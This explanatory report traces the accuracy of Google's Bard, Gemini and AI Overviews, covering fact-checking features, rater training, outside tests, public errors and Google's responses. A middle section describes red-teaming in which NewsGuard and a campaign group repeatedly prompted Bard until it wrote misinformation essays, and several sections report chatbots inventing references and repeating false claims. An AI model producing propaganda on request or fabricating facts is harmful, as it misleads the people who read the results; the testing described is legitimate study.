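Google reported that the technique improved Bard's accuracy on computational problems in its internal tests by "approximately 30%". The announcement doesn't make clear whether this was a relative increase or a rise of 30 percentage points. If Bard had previously answered half of the problems correctly, its accuracy would have risen to about 65% in the first case and about 80% in the second.

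Krawczyk and Subramanya listed three ways the technique could fail: Bard might not write a program when it should, the program might be wrong, or Bard might leave the result out of its reply. A program can also do the arithmetic correctly but calculate a different figure from the one the user wanted. Another of their examples is a question about the growth rate of someone's savings. If $1,000 becomes $1,210 in two years, the growth is 21% in total, 10.5% a year as a simple average and 10% a year with compounding. Bard still has to work out which of these the user wants.

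*Chatbots put to the test in math and logic problems* (2023), which appeared shortly before Google introduced code execution, tested three chatbots on 15 original problems and 15 published ones, giving each chatbot every problem three times. On the published problems, Bard was right in 36 of 45 attempts, or 80%, compared with 62% for GPT-4 and 42% for ChatGPT-3.5. On the original problems, it was right all three times for only 5 of the 15, the same number as ChatGPT-3.5. According to the paper, Bard could use Google's search engine, while the other two had no internet access. Bard may therefore have found some of the published solutions instead of working them out.

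*Gemini* reports a more controlled test of how much tools improve accuracy. Google took an early version of Gemini Pro for developers, fine-tuned it to use programming and search, and compared it with the same model without these tools. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Type of question | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 69.7 | 80.1 |
| Harder, competition-style mathematics | 30.7 | 41.8 |
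| General factual questions | 59.0 | 68.0 |
| Questions about recent news | 39.2 | 70.8 |

The largest gain came on recent news, but even with search the model got about three in ten of those questions wrong.

### Checking an answer against Search

Bard's "Google it" button had so far only suggested searches, leaving the user to read the results and compare them with the reply. On 19 September 2023 Google rebuilt the button so that it made the comparison itself. Pinsky (2023), in *Bard can now connect to your Google apps and services*, wrote that Bard would read its own response and "evaluate whether there is content across the web to substantiate it". The results appeared as coloured highlights, which a help page from Google explained as follows:

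| Highlight | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Green | Search found content that is likely similar to the statement |
| Orange | Search found content that is likely different, or found nothing relevant |
| None | There was too little information to judge, or the statement was not meant as a fact |

Users could click a highlighted statement to see what Search had found. They especially needed to do this for orange statements, because orange marked both claims that the web contradicted and claims that were hard to find there.

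Platformer's *How Google taught AI to doubt itself* describes a case where the check worked. Its reporter asked Bard for a history of the band Radiohead, then pressed the button. Many sentences turned green and matched what the reporter already knew. One sentence, which credited the band with "six Grammy Awards and nine Brit Awards", turned orange (the article calls the colour brown). Search had found contradictory information, and Radiohead has never won a Brit Award. The highlight covered both claims, so the user had to read the evidence to learn which was wrong.

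A green highlight is weaker evidence than it looks, because the page that Search finds may contain the same mistake, as the town council's page did in the Port Ellery example. The model may even have learned the mistake from that page, in which case the agreement adds no evidence. "Similar" content also doesn't always support a claim. A fact-checking article repeats a rumour to refute it, and a system that matches the wording but misses the refutation could count the article as support for the rumour.

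The button was therefore most useful for catching invented details on well-documented subjects, such as a famous band's awards, and least useful for catching mistakes repeated on many websites. It did not check code or tables.

LaMDA's research system checked a draft before the user saw it, whereas Bard checked a reply only afterwards, and only if the user asked. Krawczyk told Platformer that a check is often unnecessary, because nobody needs one for a poem or a draft email. That doesn't justify leaving factual replies, such as a band's history, unchecked, especially as the tool could already skip statements that weren't meant as facts. Checking every factual reply would also have required more computing and made users wait. According to *Gemini 2.5*, Google later trained its Gemini 2.0 models to call Search themselves and to send follow-up queries that verify an answer.

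Krawczyk said that Google might have created "the first language model that admits it has made a mistake". But Bard only coloured in the sentence about Radiohead, without correcting it, and left the user to decide whether it was right. A newer Google help page, *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, describes a Sources button that opens a list of links related to parts of a reply. It doesn't mention colours for agreement or conflict.

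### Email, documents and maps

On the same day in September, Google launched Bard Extensions, which let Bard fetch information from Gmail, Docs, Drive, Maps, YouTube and Google's flight and hotel services. This gave Bard access to information that training on public text could not provide, such as when a user's friends are free. In Pinsky's example, a user planning a trip to the Grand Canyon asks Bard to find dates in an email thread that suit everyone, then look up flights, hotels and the way to the airport.

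*Gemini* reports that in Google's own tests, raters preferred models with these tools to models without them 78% of the time, excluding ties, on tasks such as planning travel and finding videos. These tasks suit the tools, and raters can prefer an answer that is incorrect.

Platformer's reporter found plenty of errors. When asked for the oldest email from a friend the reporter had corresponded with on Gmail for 20 years, Bard produced one from 2021. When asked which messages might need a prompt reply, it suggested a spam message about printer ink. Google's *An overview of the Gemini app* lists three points where such errors can enter: when the model writes a query for the tool, when it reads the results, and when it uses them in the reply. A user who sees only the final answer can't tell which step went wrong in the search for the old email. The double-check button didn't work on answers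 from extensions, so the user had to check the inbox.

Bard's access to private messages also made privacy a greater concern. Pinsky promised that human reviewers would not see content from Gmail, Docs and Drive, and that Google would not use it to train Bard's model or to choose advertisements in Bard. Users could turn the extensions off at any time.

On 16 October 2026 Google added a qualification to that post about newer features that let users connect these apps to other Google services. Google processes the data to personalise those services. Depending on a user's settings, it can also use the data to train generative models, and people may review it "in limited circumstances". Google did not simply cancel its 2023 promise, because users must choose to enable the features, but someone who remembers that promise could easily agree to a new feature without realising that different terms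 apply.

### The people who judged the answers

Google relied on human raters to train and test these models. According to *Gemini*, raters compared possible replies to the same request or judged single replies, on qualities such as creativity, safety and factual accuracy. Google used their judgments for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Manyika and Hsiao compare to "rewarding a child for a job well done" in *An overview of the Gemini app*.

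The method works well for qualities that a rater can see on the page, such as clarity or a friendly tone, but it is less dependable for facts. If one reply says that Radiohead has won many awards and another wrongly says that the band has won nine Brit Awards, a rater who doesn't look up the awards may well prefer the second because it is more specific. Training would then make invented details more likely. Finding such errors takes time, and on subjects such as medicine or law it can also take expert knowledge.

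The raters' working conditions therefore affect the accuracy of the product. Bloomberg and Business Insider reported that contract workers who trained Bard, including some working through Appen and Accenture, were under extreme pressure, overworked and underpaid. In October 2023, Fortune reported concerns about thousands of low-paid contract workers, and complaints that Bard made up facts and gave potentially dangerous advice. Accenture contractors voted to join the Alphabet Workers Union that November, and Google ended its contract with Appen in January 2024.

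Google says in its paper that its agreements require suppliers to pay such workers at least a local living wage. That answers part of the complaint about pay, but it doesn't give workers more time to check a reply about drug doses or the training to recognise a wrong one.

### What outside testers found

The most widely reported tests measured whether Bard would write falsehoods on request. In April 2023 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites, asked Bard in simply worded requests to write about 100 known false narratives. Bard wrote misleading essays about 76 of the narratives, according to The Star's *Google’s Bard writes convincingly about known conspiracy theories* (2023).

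NewsGuard repeated the exercise in August with a random sample of 100 false claims from its database. Brewster and Sadeghi (2023) reported in *Red-Teaming Finds OpenAI’s ChatGPT and Google’s Bard Still Spread Misinformation* that Bard produced 80 of them and ChatGPT-4 produced 98, and concluded that there had been no progress. The figures support that conclusion, but they don't show that Bard had got worse. It produced only four more false claims than in the earlier test, a difference that could easily be chance in samples of this size.

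The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a more persistent method. For its study, *Misinformation on Bard, Google’s new AI chat*, researchers drew up 100 false and harmful narratives and spent up to 15 minutes on each, trying different prompts. Bard produced text promoting 96 of the narratives, 78 of them without any disclaimer. It failed on all ten narratives about climate change, but on only five of the ten about vaccines.

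The 78% is a share of topics, so it is a poor measure of how often an individual reply was false. If each attempt had a 10% chance of producing a false text without a disclaimer, and a researcher made 15 independent attempts on a topic, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or about 79%. The real figures may have been quite different, but a high score in this kind of test is compatible with a much lower failure rate per reply. The group found that when researchers asked simple questions about the narratives, Bard usually refused to answer or disagreed with the false claim.

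These tests still matter for safety, because someone who wants propaganda can keep trying until a chatbot provides it, and the people who read the result on social media never see the failed attempts. The tests are much weaker evidence of what Bard would tell a user who wants to know whether a vaccine is safe, because it wouldn't normally answer a sincere question with the essay it would write for a propagandist.

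*Stochastic lies*, a peer-reviewed study, tested chatbots on Russian disinformation about the war in Ukraine. In October 2023 its researchers entered 28 prompts four times each into Bard, Bing Chat and Perplexity, a search chatbot. They compared the 336 replies with answers from three experts on Russian disinformation. Bard's replies fully agreed with the experts' answers in 73% of cases, Perplexity's in 64% and Bing Chat's in 56%.

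Bard was the most accurate of the three chatbots, although it rarely cited sources that readers could check and the other two usually did. But Bard wrongly treated the claim that Ukraine had committed genocide in the Donbas region as open to debate, while the other two firmly rejected it. The researchers also found that a chatbot could answer the same prompt accurately for one user and falsely for another. They thought the most likely reason was the randomness in how chatbots choose words.

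Bard did far worse when researchers asked it for academic references. Chelli, Descamps and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, asked chatbots to find the studies used in 11 published medical reviews. Of the 104 references that Bard supplied, 95 did not match any real paper. The other nine were real papers, but none belonged to the reviews. GPT-4 invented 34 of its 119 references. Bard often offered several versions of the same made-up paper, with slightly different titles and journals. References follow a strict pattern of names, title, journal and year, so a model can easily predict one that looks right.

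Bard's score thus depended heavily on what testers asked. None of them used a random sample of the questions people actually asked Bard, which only Google had. NewsGuard later switched to a monthly audit, and its *August 2024 -- AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2024) found that ten chatbots together repeated false claims 18% of the time. This combined figure doesn't show whether Google's chatbot had improved.

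### Europe, and the name Gemini

Google dropped Bard's waiting list in May 2023 and opened it to the public in more than 180 countries and territories. Tom's Guide's *Google Bard waitlist is gone* (2023) noted that people in the European Union and Canada still had no access. Google planned a European launch for June, but Ireland's Data Protection Commission delayed it and asked for an assessment of the risks to people's personal data. Bard reached the EU in July. Because the regulator objected on privacy grounds, the delay does not show that Google had to meet a higher standard of accuracy in Europe. Google moved Bard to Gemini Pro in December, and that update also reached Europe later.

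Google renamed Bard to Gemini on 8 February 2024. According to Hsiao (2024), Bard had always been meant to give people direct access to Google's models, and the new name reflected this because Gemini was Google's most capable model family. By then the chatbot was available in over 40 languages and more than 230 countries and territories. Google also began selling a subscription, Gemini Advanced, which gave access to a larger model called Ultra.

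Renaming Bard to Gemini brought the chatbot closer to Google's main business. Google could have dropped the separate Bard brand if the experiment failed, but a failure of "Gemini" would also reflect on the models that Google sells to developers. In an overview last updated in July 2024, Google says it "initially launched Gemini (then called Bard) as an experiment" and now calls the chatbot "a versatile AI tool". Google did not announce that the chatbot had reached a particular level of accuracy before it stopped being an experiment.

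Google kept warning users about Bard's errors but changed the wording. A later notice on Bard's homepage read "Bard may display inaccurate info, including about people, so double-check its responses." Microsoft's *Google Bard* reproduces it as an example of how to discourage overreliance on AI. Unlike the launch notice, it didn't mention offensive replies or Google's views, and it showed the advice to double-check to users who would never have opened the FAQ page. Google kept that advice after renaming Bard Gemini, and Gemini's privacy notice told people not to rely on its replies as medical, legal or financial advice.

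Users still needed the warning. Later that year, *Evaluating the Accuracy of Chatbots in Financial Literature* (2024) examined 150 citations from each of three chatbots. It classed 76.7% of the citations from Gemini Advanced, the paid version, as hallucinated, compared with 20% of those from OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o.

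## May 2023 to the end of 2024: generated answers are put into Google Search

While Google was presenting Bard as a companion to Search, it was also preparing generated answers for Search itself. On 10 May 2023 it announced a trial called the Search Generative Experience (SGE). Two weeks later it began giving access to people in the United States who had signed up (Esmaeilzadeh and Venkatachary, 2023, *3 new ways generative AI can help you search*).

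For some searches, participants saw a generated "snapshot" above the ordinary results, with links and suggested follow-up questions. They could expand it to see which pages supported it. Google's *Supercharging Search with generative AI* gives the example of a family with a dog and children under three choosing between Bryce Canyon and Arches national parks. Like Pichai's earlier example of choosing between the piano and the guitar, this has no single right answer.

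### How SGE differed from Bard

Google had promoted Bard for drafting and brainstorming, but SGE used some of the same technology for a narrower job. According to *A new way to search with generative AI* (Venkatachary, 2023), Google's overview of the trial, SGE ran on several models, including PaLM 2, which then powered Bard. Google had trained these models for search tasks, such as finding good web pages to support what they wrote.

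Google also designed SGE to decline questions more often, giving no answer when the web held little reliable information on a subject, a situation known as a "data void". For questions about health and money, it was meant to rely more heavily on trustworthy sources and add warnings. Search Engine Land's *Test driving Google's Search Generative Experience* found that SGE often declined medical and financial questions. Every answer carried a notice that the quality of the information might vary.

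Google also decided that SGE should have no persona. It trained the models to sound neutral and not to write in the first person, so SGE was not supposed to claim to have favourite songs, as Bard had, or moods, as LaMDA had when it played Pluto.

This didn't always work. In a demonstration described by The Verge and quoted by Nieman Lab, a reporter searched for the singer Adele, and the snapshot included a remark that her concerts were better than her albums. Liz Reid, a Google vice president who later became head of Search, traced the sentence to a music blog and acknowledged it was something of a system failure. The model had repeated a blogger's opinion without naming the blogger, so the opinion read like Google's own.

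### Fluent answers hid more errors

Google also limited how conversational SGE could be, a choice Venkatachary explained under the heading "Factuality v. fluidity". The company had found that models made more mistakes when it gave them leeway to write "fluid, human-sounding responses". Human evaluators were also more likely to trust such responses and less likely to catch the errors in them. Google warned that people might not find SGE a free-flowing brainstorming partner.

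The two effects make each other worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plain style produces errors in 4 answers out of 100 and evaluators catch half of them, while a fluent style produces errors in 6 and evaluators catch a third. Evaluators then miss two errors in the plain style and four in the fluent one, twice as many, although the fluent style produces only 50% more errors.

Google also used evaluators' ratings to train the models. As with Bard, training could therefore reward errors that the evaluators had missed.

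Venkatachary gave no figures and did not describe the tests, so the size of the effect is unknown. LaMDA became both livelier and better grounded after fine-tuning, but its crowdworkers' checks for errors could have outweighed any harm from the livelier style.

Google didn't intend the restraint to be permanent. Reid told Fast Company that it had chosen to start with more factuality and "then over time, build up fluidity". When Google widened the trial later in 2023, *How we’re responsibly expanding access to generative AI in Search* cited especially positive feedback from users aged 18 to 24, who liked being able to search in a "more conversational, natural way". Google had found that this quality could make errors harder to notice. By October the trial included Japan, India and American teenagers, and Venkatachary's revised overview that month kept the warning about fluency.

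### From volunteers to everyone in the United States

In March 2024 Google began showing generated answers to a small share of American users who had not joined the trial. Schwartz wrote in *Google starts testing AI overviews from SGE in main Google search interface* that Google wanted to learn how the general population would respond. The test was sensible because volunteers know what they are looking at and are probably keener on it than most people.

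Less than two months later, on 14 May, Google started releasing the feature to everyone in the United States as AI Overviews. Reid (2024), in *Generative AI in Search*, expected it to reach hundreds of millions of people that week and more than a billion by the end of the year. It ran on a new Gemini model customised for Search. Participants in the trial had used generated answers billions of times, but Reid didn't say how many of those came from the new model.

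The new users hadn't asked for AI Overviews and couldn't switch them off. They could choose a "Web" filter that showed just links, but only after making a search. Google also seemed to show overviews less often than it had shown SGE's answers, according to 9to5Google (2024).

### Glue, rocks and a misread chapter

Within days, people were sharing absurd answers on social media. The table compares three of them with the false plant name from Bard's launch post.

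| Generated claim | Source | Was the claim in the source? |
|---|---|---|
| Glue helps cheese stick to pizza | A joke on Reddit | Yes |
| People should eat a small rock every day | Satire on a software company's website | Yes |
| The United States has had one Muslim president | A chapter in an academic book | No |
| The ZZ plant is *Zamioculcas zamioculcas* (Bard) | None given | There was no source to check |

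When someone searched for help with cheese that wouldn't stick to pizza, the overview suggested adding an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue to the sauce. The Daily Dot's *Google’s news AI search pulls answers from decade-old Reddit troll post* traced the idea to an 11-year-old comment, whose writer said glue would give the pizza "a little unique flavor".

Chirag Shah, who studies online search at the University of Washington, explained the failure in MIT Technology Review's *Why Google's AI Overviews gets things wrong*. The system retrieved the comment because it was relevant to the search, but "the generation part of the process doesn't question that". "Glue" is normally a very unlikely word in a pizza recipe, but it becomes much more likely once the model has a comment recommending it, so the model might well have given better advice without searching.

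The neutral style probably made the joke harder to recognise. On Reddit, a reader can see who wrote a comment, how others replied and whether the tone is serious. The overview removed those clues and presented the suggestion as a cooking tip.

404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith*, whose title names the commenter, linked the error to Google's yearly payment to Reddit for data. The payment may have been unrelated, because ordinary Google searches already returned public Reddit threads.

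The rock answer had a different cause. Hardly anyone had written seriously about how many rocks to eat, but the satirical newspaper *The Onion* had published an article in which geologists recommended at least one a day. ResFrac, a company that makes geological software, reposted part of it as *Geologists Recommend Eating At Least One Small Rock Per Day* (2021) because the photograph showed one of its advisers. The company later added a note to the post welcoming "our AI visitors".

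The repost made the satire harder to detect. A filter that excluded *The Onion*'s website would have missed it, and a geological company looks like a reasonable source on rocks. The overview, reproduced by Gruber (2024), attributed the advice to geologists at UC Berkeley. It then added that "some say" eating pebbles is a bad idea because they can get stuck in the intestine, which presented the joke and the medical fact as competing opinions.

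In the third case, the system misread a serious source, so a better choice of sources wouldn't have prevented the error. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, asked how many Muslim presidents the United States had had. The overview named Barack Obama, who is a Christian. It drew on an academic text titled *Barack Hussein Obama: America's First Muslim President?* and, according to Mitchell, took it to mean the opposite of what its author had argued.

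Another overview listed university degrees earned between 1947 and 2012 for Andrew Johnson, a president who died in 1875. MIT Technology Review gave no cause, but the dates suggest that the system confused him with later graduates of the same name. The web pages about those graduates may each have been accurate, in which case the error came from combining them.

Unlike Bard's false plant name, all these errors began with real pages, so they need different remedies. Retrieval can correct an invented plant name, but it supplied the advice about glue and rocks. Links also help readers less in such cases. The link about rocks led to the same advice on the company's page, although the repost did link to *The Onion*. A reader who opened the source for the Obama answer could have discovered the mistake, but only by reading past the title.

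### Wild mushrooms

Some less obvious errors were more dangerous than the funny ones, such as advice to eat rocks, which most people would know to ignore. In a report carried by Newsday (2024), the Associated Press asked Google which wild mushrooms are edible and showed the overview to Mary Catherine Aime, a mushroom expert at Purdue University. She found it mostly correct but said its omissions could make someone ill or even kill them. For example, the overview advised looking for puffballs with solid white flesh, which many potentially deadly lookalikes also have.

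A measure that checks each sentence against a source could score that overview highly, since most of its statements were true. The overview was dangerous because of what it left out, and a reader who needs to ask which mushrooms are safe is unlikely to notice the omission.

*Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry* (Sarkar, 2025) defends the silly answers. Sarkar argues that people who search for how many rocks to eat already know the answer and want something funny to share, so a sensible reply would disappoint them. This is a fair account of most rock searches after the first screenshots spread. It fits the pizza search less well, since a cook could easily mean it seriously, and it doesn't apply to the mushrooms. Sarkar also warns researchers that the silly examples can distract from genuine failures, and accepts that subtler errors can mislead people who sincerely want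 information.

### Reid's explanation

Reid responded on 30 May in Google's *AI Overviews*. She wrote that the system did more than generate text from its training data, because Google had built it to show only information "backed up by top web results". She said Overviews therefore "generally don't 'hallucinate'" in the way other language-model products might. She attributed most errors to the system misreading queries or nuances of language on web pages, or to a shortage of good information.

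Reid called the rock search a data void and said practically nobody had asked the question before the screenshots spread. She also said many screenshots were fake, including some that appeared to show dangerous advice about depression, smoking in pregnancy and leaving dogs in cars.

Google had made more than a dozen technical changes. Reid listed these among them:

- better detection of nonsensical queries, and less use of satire and humour
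- less use of posts by ordinary users where they might give misleading advice
- fewer overviews for kinds of query where they had not proved helpful
- further restrictions on overviews about health

Most of these changes affected when Google showed an overview or which pages it used. None was clearly aimed at the misreading behind the Obama answer, which Google had removed under its content policies. The limit on user posts also has a drawback, because forums contain useful first-hand advice as well as jokes.

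The results were mixed. Fortune (2024) searched for pizza, cheese and glue in June and got no overview. The Associated Press repeated its mushroom question on 31 May and got a different answer, which Aime still called "problematic". The new answer said chanterelles look like seashells or flowers, which she said was untrue.

### What the explanation claimed

Reid's statement about hallucination concerns where the information came from, not whether the answers were right. The glue and rock answers fit her description of how the system worked, because both were backed by pages that Google had retrieved. Shah told the Associated Press that even if the system was "technically not making stuff up", it was still bringing back false information, and that finding good information was supposed to be Google's main business.

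The statement is less accurate for the Obama answer. The system wrote a claim that contradicted its source, which many researchers would also call a hallucination. A year earlier, Google's overview of SGE had listed hallucination and misread sources as separate known limitations. On hallucination, it said that SGE, like all products based on language models, "may sometimes misrepresent facts." Reid's "generally" allows for exceptions, but she gave no figure for how common they were.

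In one of her two numerical comparisons, Reid said that overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, the short extracts that Google had long placed above its results. She didn't give the accuracy of either, so both could have been wrong 1% of the time or 10% of the time.

Google's other figure was that it had found a violation of its content policies on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries with an overview. Those policies forbid harmful, obscene and some other content, but not most false statements, so a wrong date for a lighthouse wouldn't count. The glue answer may not have counted either, since Reid described it only as "less-than-helpful advice". The figure also leaves out violations that Google didn't find, and because it counts unique queries, it doesn't show how many people saw each answer.

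Pixel Envy's *Google Comments on Its Sloppy Summaries* objected to her point about unusual searches. It argued that Google had promoted generated answers for unusual questions, such as a request for a week of cheap microwave meals for a student in a dormitory, and then blamed an unusual question for a failure. Reid's launch post had a similar example, a search for yoga studios in Boston with their introductory offers and the walking time from Beacon Hill.

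The objection is right that rarity doesn't excuse a mistake, but the two kinds of search differ. The web has plenty of serious pages about microwave meals, which the system has to combine, but hardly any about eating rocks. Google had recognised this problem in May 2023, when it said SGE should not answer in a data void.

The rock and Obama questions also rest on false assumptions, that people should eat some rocks and that there has been a Muslim president. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Rolls Out Updates To The Search Generative Experience Including Algorithm Improvements* (2023) reported that Google had made changes that September to stop SGE from appearing to confirm false or offensive premises. So testers knew about these weaknesses well before the launch, even if nobody had tested the rock question.

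### Fourteen months from a separate site to the results page

Mollman reported that Bard's product lead had assured employees in March 2023 that Bard was not search. Less than 14 months after Bard opened to the public, Google was showing generated answers at the top of its main results page.

Google said it added generated answers because they made Search better. Reid wrote at the launch that people with AI Overviews searched more and were more satisfied with the results, and that the system could answer a question in one search that used to take several. She later told Albergotti, in *Google's head of search on the company's AI transition*, that Google had always wanted to organise the world's information, but that much of it was fragmented and hard to combine. The argument is reasonable for comparing national parks. But satisfaction is weak evidence of accuracy, especially as Google had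 found that people trust fluent answers more and notice fewer of their errors.

Reid gave staff another reason at a meeting in June 2024, according to a CNBC report reprinted by EMEA Tribune (2024). She said Google should not "hold back features just because there might be occasional problems", because testing would never find every problem. Real use had shown, for example, that the system had to judge individual passages as well as whole pages or websites.

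Her point about testing is sound, since LaMDA's safety test had also been too small to catch rare failures reliably. If one search in a million produces absurd advice, a test of 100,000 random searches will probably miss it, while a billion searches would produce about 1,000 such answers. But each of those answers reaches someone who didn't volunteer to test the system. Testers can also choose searches that are likely to fail, since they already know that data voids, false premises and misread pages cause trouble.

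Reid's position was a clear change from the caution Google's executives had urged in December 2022. CNBC linked the new urgency to competition from OpenAI and Microsoft.

Critics saw a commercial motive. Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* argued that Google was giving people fewer and fewer reasons to leave its "walled garden", and noted that the company was preparing to put advertisements in the overviews. Google had promised from the start of SGE that advertisements would keep their place on the page, while Bard's separate site carried none. Moving generated answers into Search therefore put them on a page that already earned money. Reid's stated reasons may still have been sincere, because a company can expect a feature to help both its users and its revenue.

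Shah criticised Google for taking away people's choice. He told MIT Technology Review that AI Overviews were still at a test stage and should be "completely optional" until they were reliable. Google kept them on by default and expanded them. By December 2024 they were available in more than 100 countries and territories, but in no EU member state. In a help page from that month, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, Google called them a core feature of Search that users could not turn off, and warned that they "can and will make mistakes".

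## 2025 and 2026: the assistant and Search are brought together

At the end of 2024, AI Overviews gave users a generated paragraph above the links, but they had to leave Search and open the Gemini app to converse with a model. Google largely removed this separation over the next two years. In March 2025, it began testing AI Mode, the conversational part of Search, and described it in *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search*. Google opened AI Mode to everyone in the United States in May, and by June it had removed "experiment" from the title, which became *AI Overviews and AI Mode in Search* (2025).

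Google also announced in March 2025 that Gemini would replace its voice assistant, Google Assistant, on most phones that year. In December it extended the change into 2026. De Freitas and Shazeer had asked years earlier to put their chatbot in Assistant, but executives refused.

### One box for searches and conversations

At its I/O conference in May 2026, Google presented what it called an "intelligent AI-powered Search box", its "biggest upgrade in over 25 years". Common Sense Media's risk assessment, *Google Search*, focuses more on a smaller change, the "Ask Anything" box that Google added at the bottom of every AI Overview. A question typed there takes the user straight into AI Mode. Users still have to click to enter AI Mode, but they can't switch off either feature.

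Google also promised more personal answers. *Google's AI Overviews are way too chatty and personal* (Mehta, 2026) called these "hyperpersonalized responses" and said Google was moving to eliminate the distinction between Search and Gemini.

Google added more links and more text to its generated answers. Two weeks before the conference, Budaraju's *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* (2026) announced changes to how AI Mode and AI Overviews show links, meant to help people find original content and "authentic voices". In August Google made AI Overviews longer and more detailed, which WinFuture's *Google gegen Website-Betreiber* (2026) called bad news for the open web. More links make an answer easier to check, but a longer answer pushes the ordinary results further down the page.

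In November 2026, Google changed the ranking of pages and the model that reads them at almost the same time. Southern (2026), in *Google's November 2026 Core Update Starts Rolling Out*, reported a worldwide change to the ranking systems on 10 November, which Google called a regular update. A couple of days later, Google announced the "Gemini 4 Hydrogen" update to Search. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*, objected to changing two such closely connected systems at once. If an answer got better or worse that month, an outsider could hardly tell whether Google had retrieved different pages or the new model had read the same pages differently.

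Google put the Gemini app at 1 billion users in October 2026. For Search, Pichai told investors in July 2025 that AI Overviews had more than 2 billion users a month, and that AI Mode had more than 100 million in the United States and India. People who open the Gemini app or AI Mode have chosen to talk to a model, but someone who sees an AI Overview may only have wanted a link. The 2 billion figure therefore measures how many people Google shows generated answers to, and is weak evidence of how many want or trust them.

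### From "an early experiment" to "can and will make mistakes"

Hsiao and Collins introduced Bard in 2023 as "an early experiment", and Google warned under the text box that Bard might display inaccurate or offensive information. Google no longer describes AI Overviews as a trial, but its warning is now blunter. Google still writes on its help page that they "may provide inaccurate or offensive information", and repeats its 2024 statement that they "can and will make mistakes". It also still uses the old label in some places, such as the audio version of Budaraju's post, which was made by Google's own AI and has the note "Generative AI is experimental".

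The help page's advice to users has become more specific. An earlier version told people to "think critically" about responses and to check important information in several sources. The 2026 version keeps the advice about sources and also recommends asking "multiple versions of your question to get the best answers".

Rephrasing a question works much like comparing Bard's drafts, and it is just as poor at catching errors that most pages repeat. But rephrasing in Search can also retrieve different pages, which Bard's three drafts of one reply may not have done. People may also stop rephrasing when they get the answer they hoped for, and the phrase "best answers" does nothing to discourage that.

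The help page leaves users to check the answers themselves, as they had to in 2023. Bard's users had signed up for an experiment on a separate website, but AI Overviews appear in Search, where people used to check what Bard had told them.

### Following one question through the system

Google described how it makes these answers in *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, a document for website owners that appeared in November 2026. The timing was probably linked to a deadline set by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator. The CMA had given Google until 3 December to explain how it selects publishers' content for attribution, monitors the accuracy of attributions and approaches factuality, and how publishers can report mistakes. The CMA lists these duties in *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026), and Google's document covers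 the same subjects.

A separate Google guide uses the question "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds". That question and the three related searches below come from Google, and the steps follow the document as Schwartz quotes it. The pages and the answer are invented.

1. Google searches its index and examines the ranked results to make sure they are relevant. A page about weeding vegetable beds might match most of the words but drop out here. The system gives the model snippets, or short extracts, from the results.
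2. The model may run related searches at the same time, here for lawn weedkillers, for chemical-free methods and for ways to prevent weeds. Google calls this query fan-out. The searches bring in a page on weedkillers, one on pulling weeds by hand and one on a spring treatment that stops weed seeds from sprouting.
3. The model writes an answer from this material. It recommends the spring treatment against new weeds and fresh grass seed for the bare patches.
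4. The system links to pages that support the answer. To decide which links to show and how, it balances relevance and quality against a clear layout and a diverse set of sources.

The invented answer combines correct advice from two pages, one on treating weeds and one on sowing grass, but the two conflict. Many treatments that stop weed seeds from sprouting also stop grass seed, so a reader who applies one and sows in the same week wastes the seed. Checking each sentence against its source would not reveal the problem. A gardener who wrote a single page about the whole job would be more likely to mention the conflict.

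Fan-out helps because the first search alone might have found only pages about weedkillers, which don't help people who want to avoid chemicals. Using more pages can also reduce errors. If three independent pages each have a 90% chance of being right and the model follows the majority, it will be right about 97% of the time (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972). However, web pages often copy from one another, and then three pages are little more reliable than one.

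Reading more pages also raises the chance of finding a seriously misleading passage. If each page has a 2% chance of containing one, the chance of finding at least one is about 10% with five pages and 33% with twenty (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33). Whether fan-out makes an answer more accurate therefore depends on how well the model recognises a misleading page among the others, which it failed to do in 2024 when one page contained a joke about glue.

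Language models also affect retrieval. Google (2023) explained in its overview of the Search trial that a model called BERT had already helped Search understand words in context instead of one at a time, so people could type longer, more conversational questions. If the system misjudges what the user means during retrieval, the model that writes the answer can answer the wrong question even if it summarises its material accurately.

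### Snippets and supporting links

Using snippets saves computing, but they can omit context needed to understand a passage. Someone reading the whole page might notice that an article is satire, or that a chapter title states a view the author later rejects, but an extract of a few lines may not include those clues. Google writes in its guide that its systems review "the specific information" on the retrieved pages, a phrase that does not specify how much of each page the model processes.

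*Explaining grounding* (Rijo, 2026) describes a grounded response as one that carries a record of the passages that informed it, the queries that fetched them and the part of the answer each source supports. Google describes its links more loosely. The model writes from the results it found and "then cites and links to the pages that support the information". *AI features and your website* adds that Google's models identify more supporting pages while they generate a response.

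A linked page may therefore support a sentence without being its source. A good supporting page is just as useful for checking a claim, but less useful for tracing an error. If the model took a wrong date from a forum and the system then linked to a newspaper with the same wrong date, the reader would see a respectable source and never learn about the forum.

To appear in Google's generative Search features, a page must be in Google's index and eligible to be shown in Search with a snippet (Dobler, 2026, *AI Overviews verlinken nur Seiten, die Google mit Textauszug anzeigen darf*). The website must also be included in these features through Search Console, Google's tool for site owners. If a medical publisher withholds its pages, Google must answer from other pages, and the answer may be worse even if the model works correctly.

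### Checks before and after an answer appears

Google's system then applies checks before it shows a response, according to the document, which also covers continuing evaluation and improvements. Which errors such checks can catch depends on what they compare. Checking each sentence against its linked page could have caught the claim about a Muslim president, but not the advice to eat rocks, which the linked page did support. To catch that, the system would have to judge the page itself or compare it with other sources.

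Search has an advantage over a chatbot here because it can leave out the answer and still show the links. Google has said that AI Overviews appear only when its systems determine that they are "additive to classic Search", and that they often don't appear.

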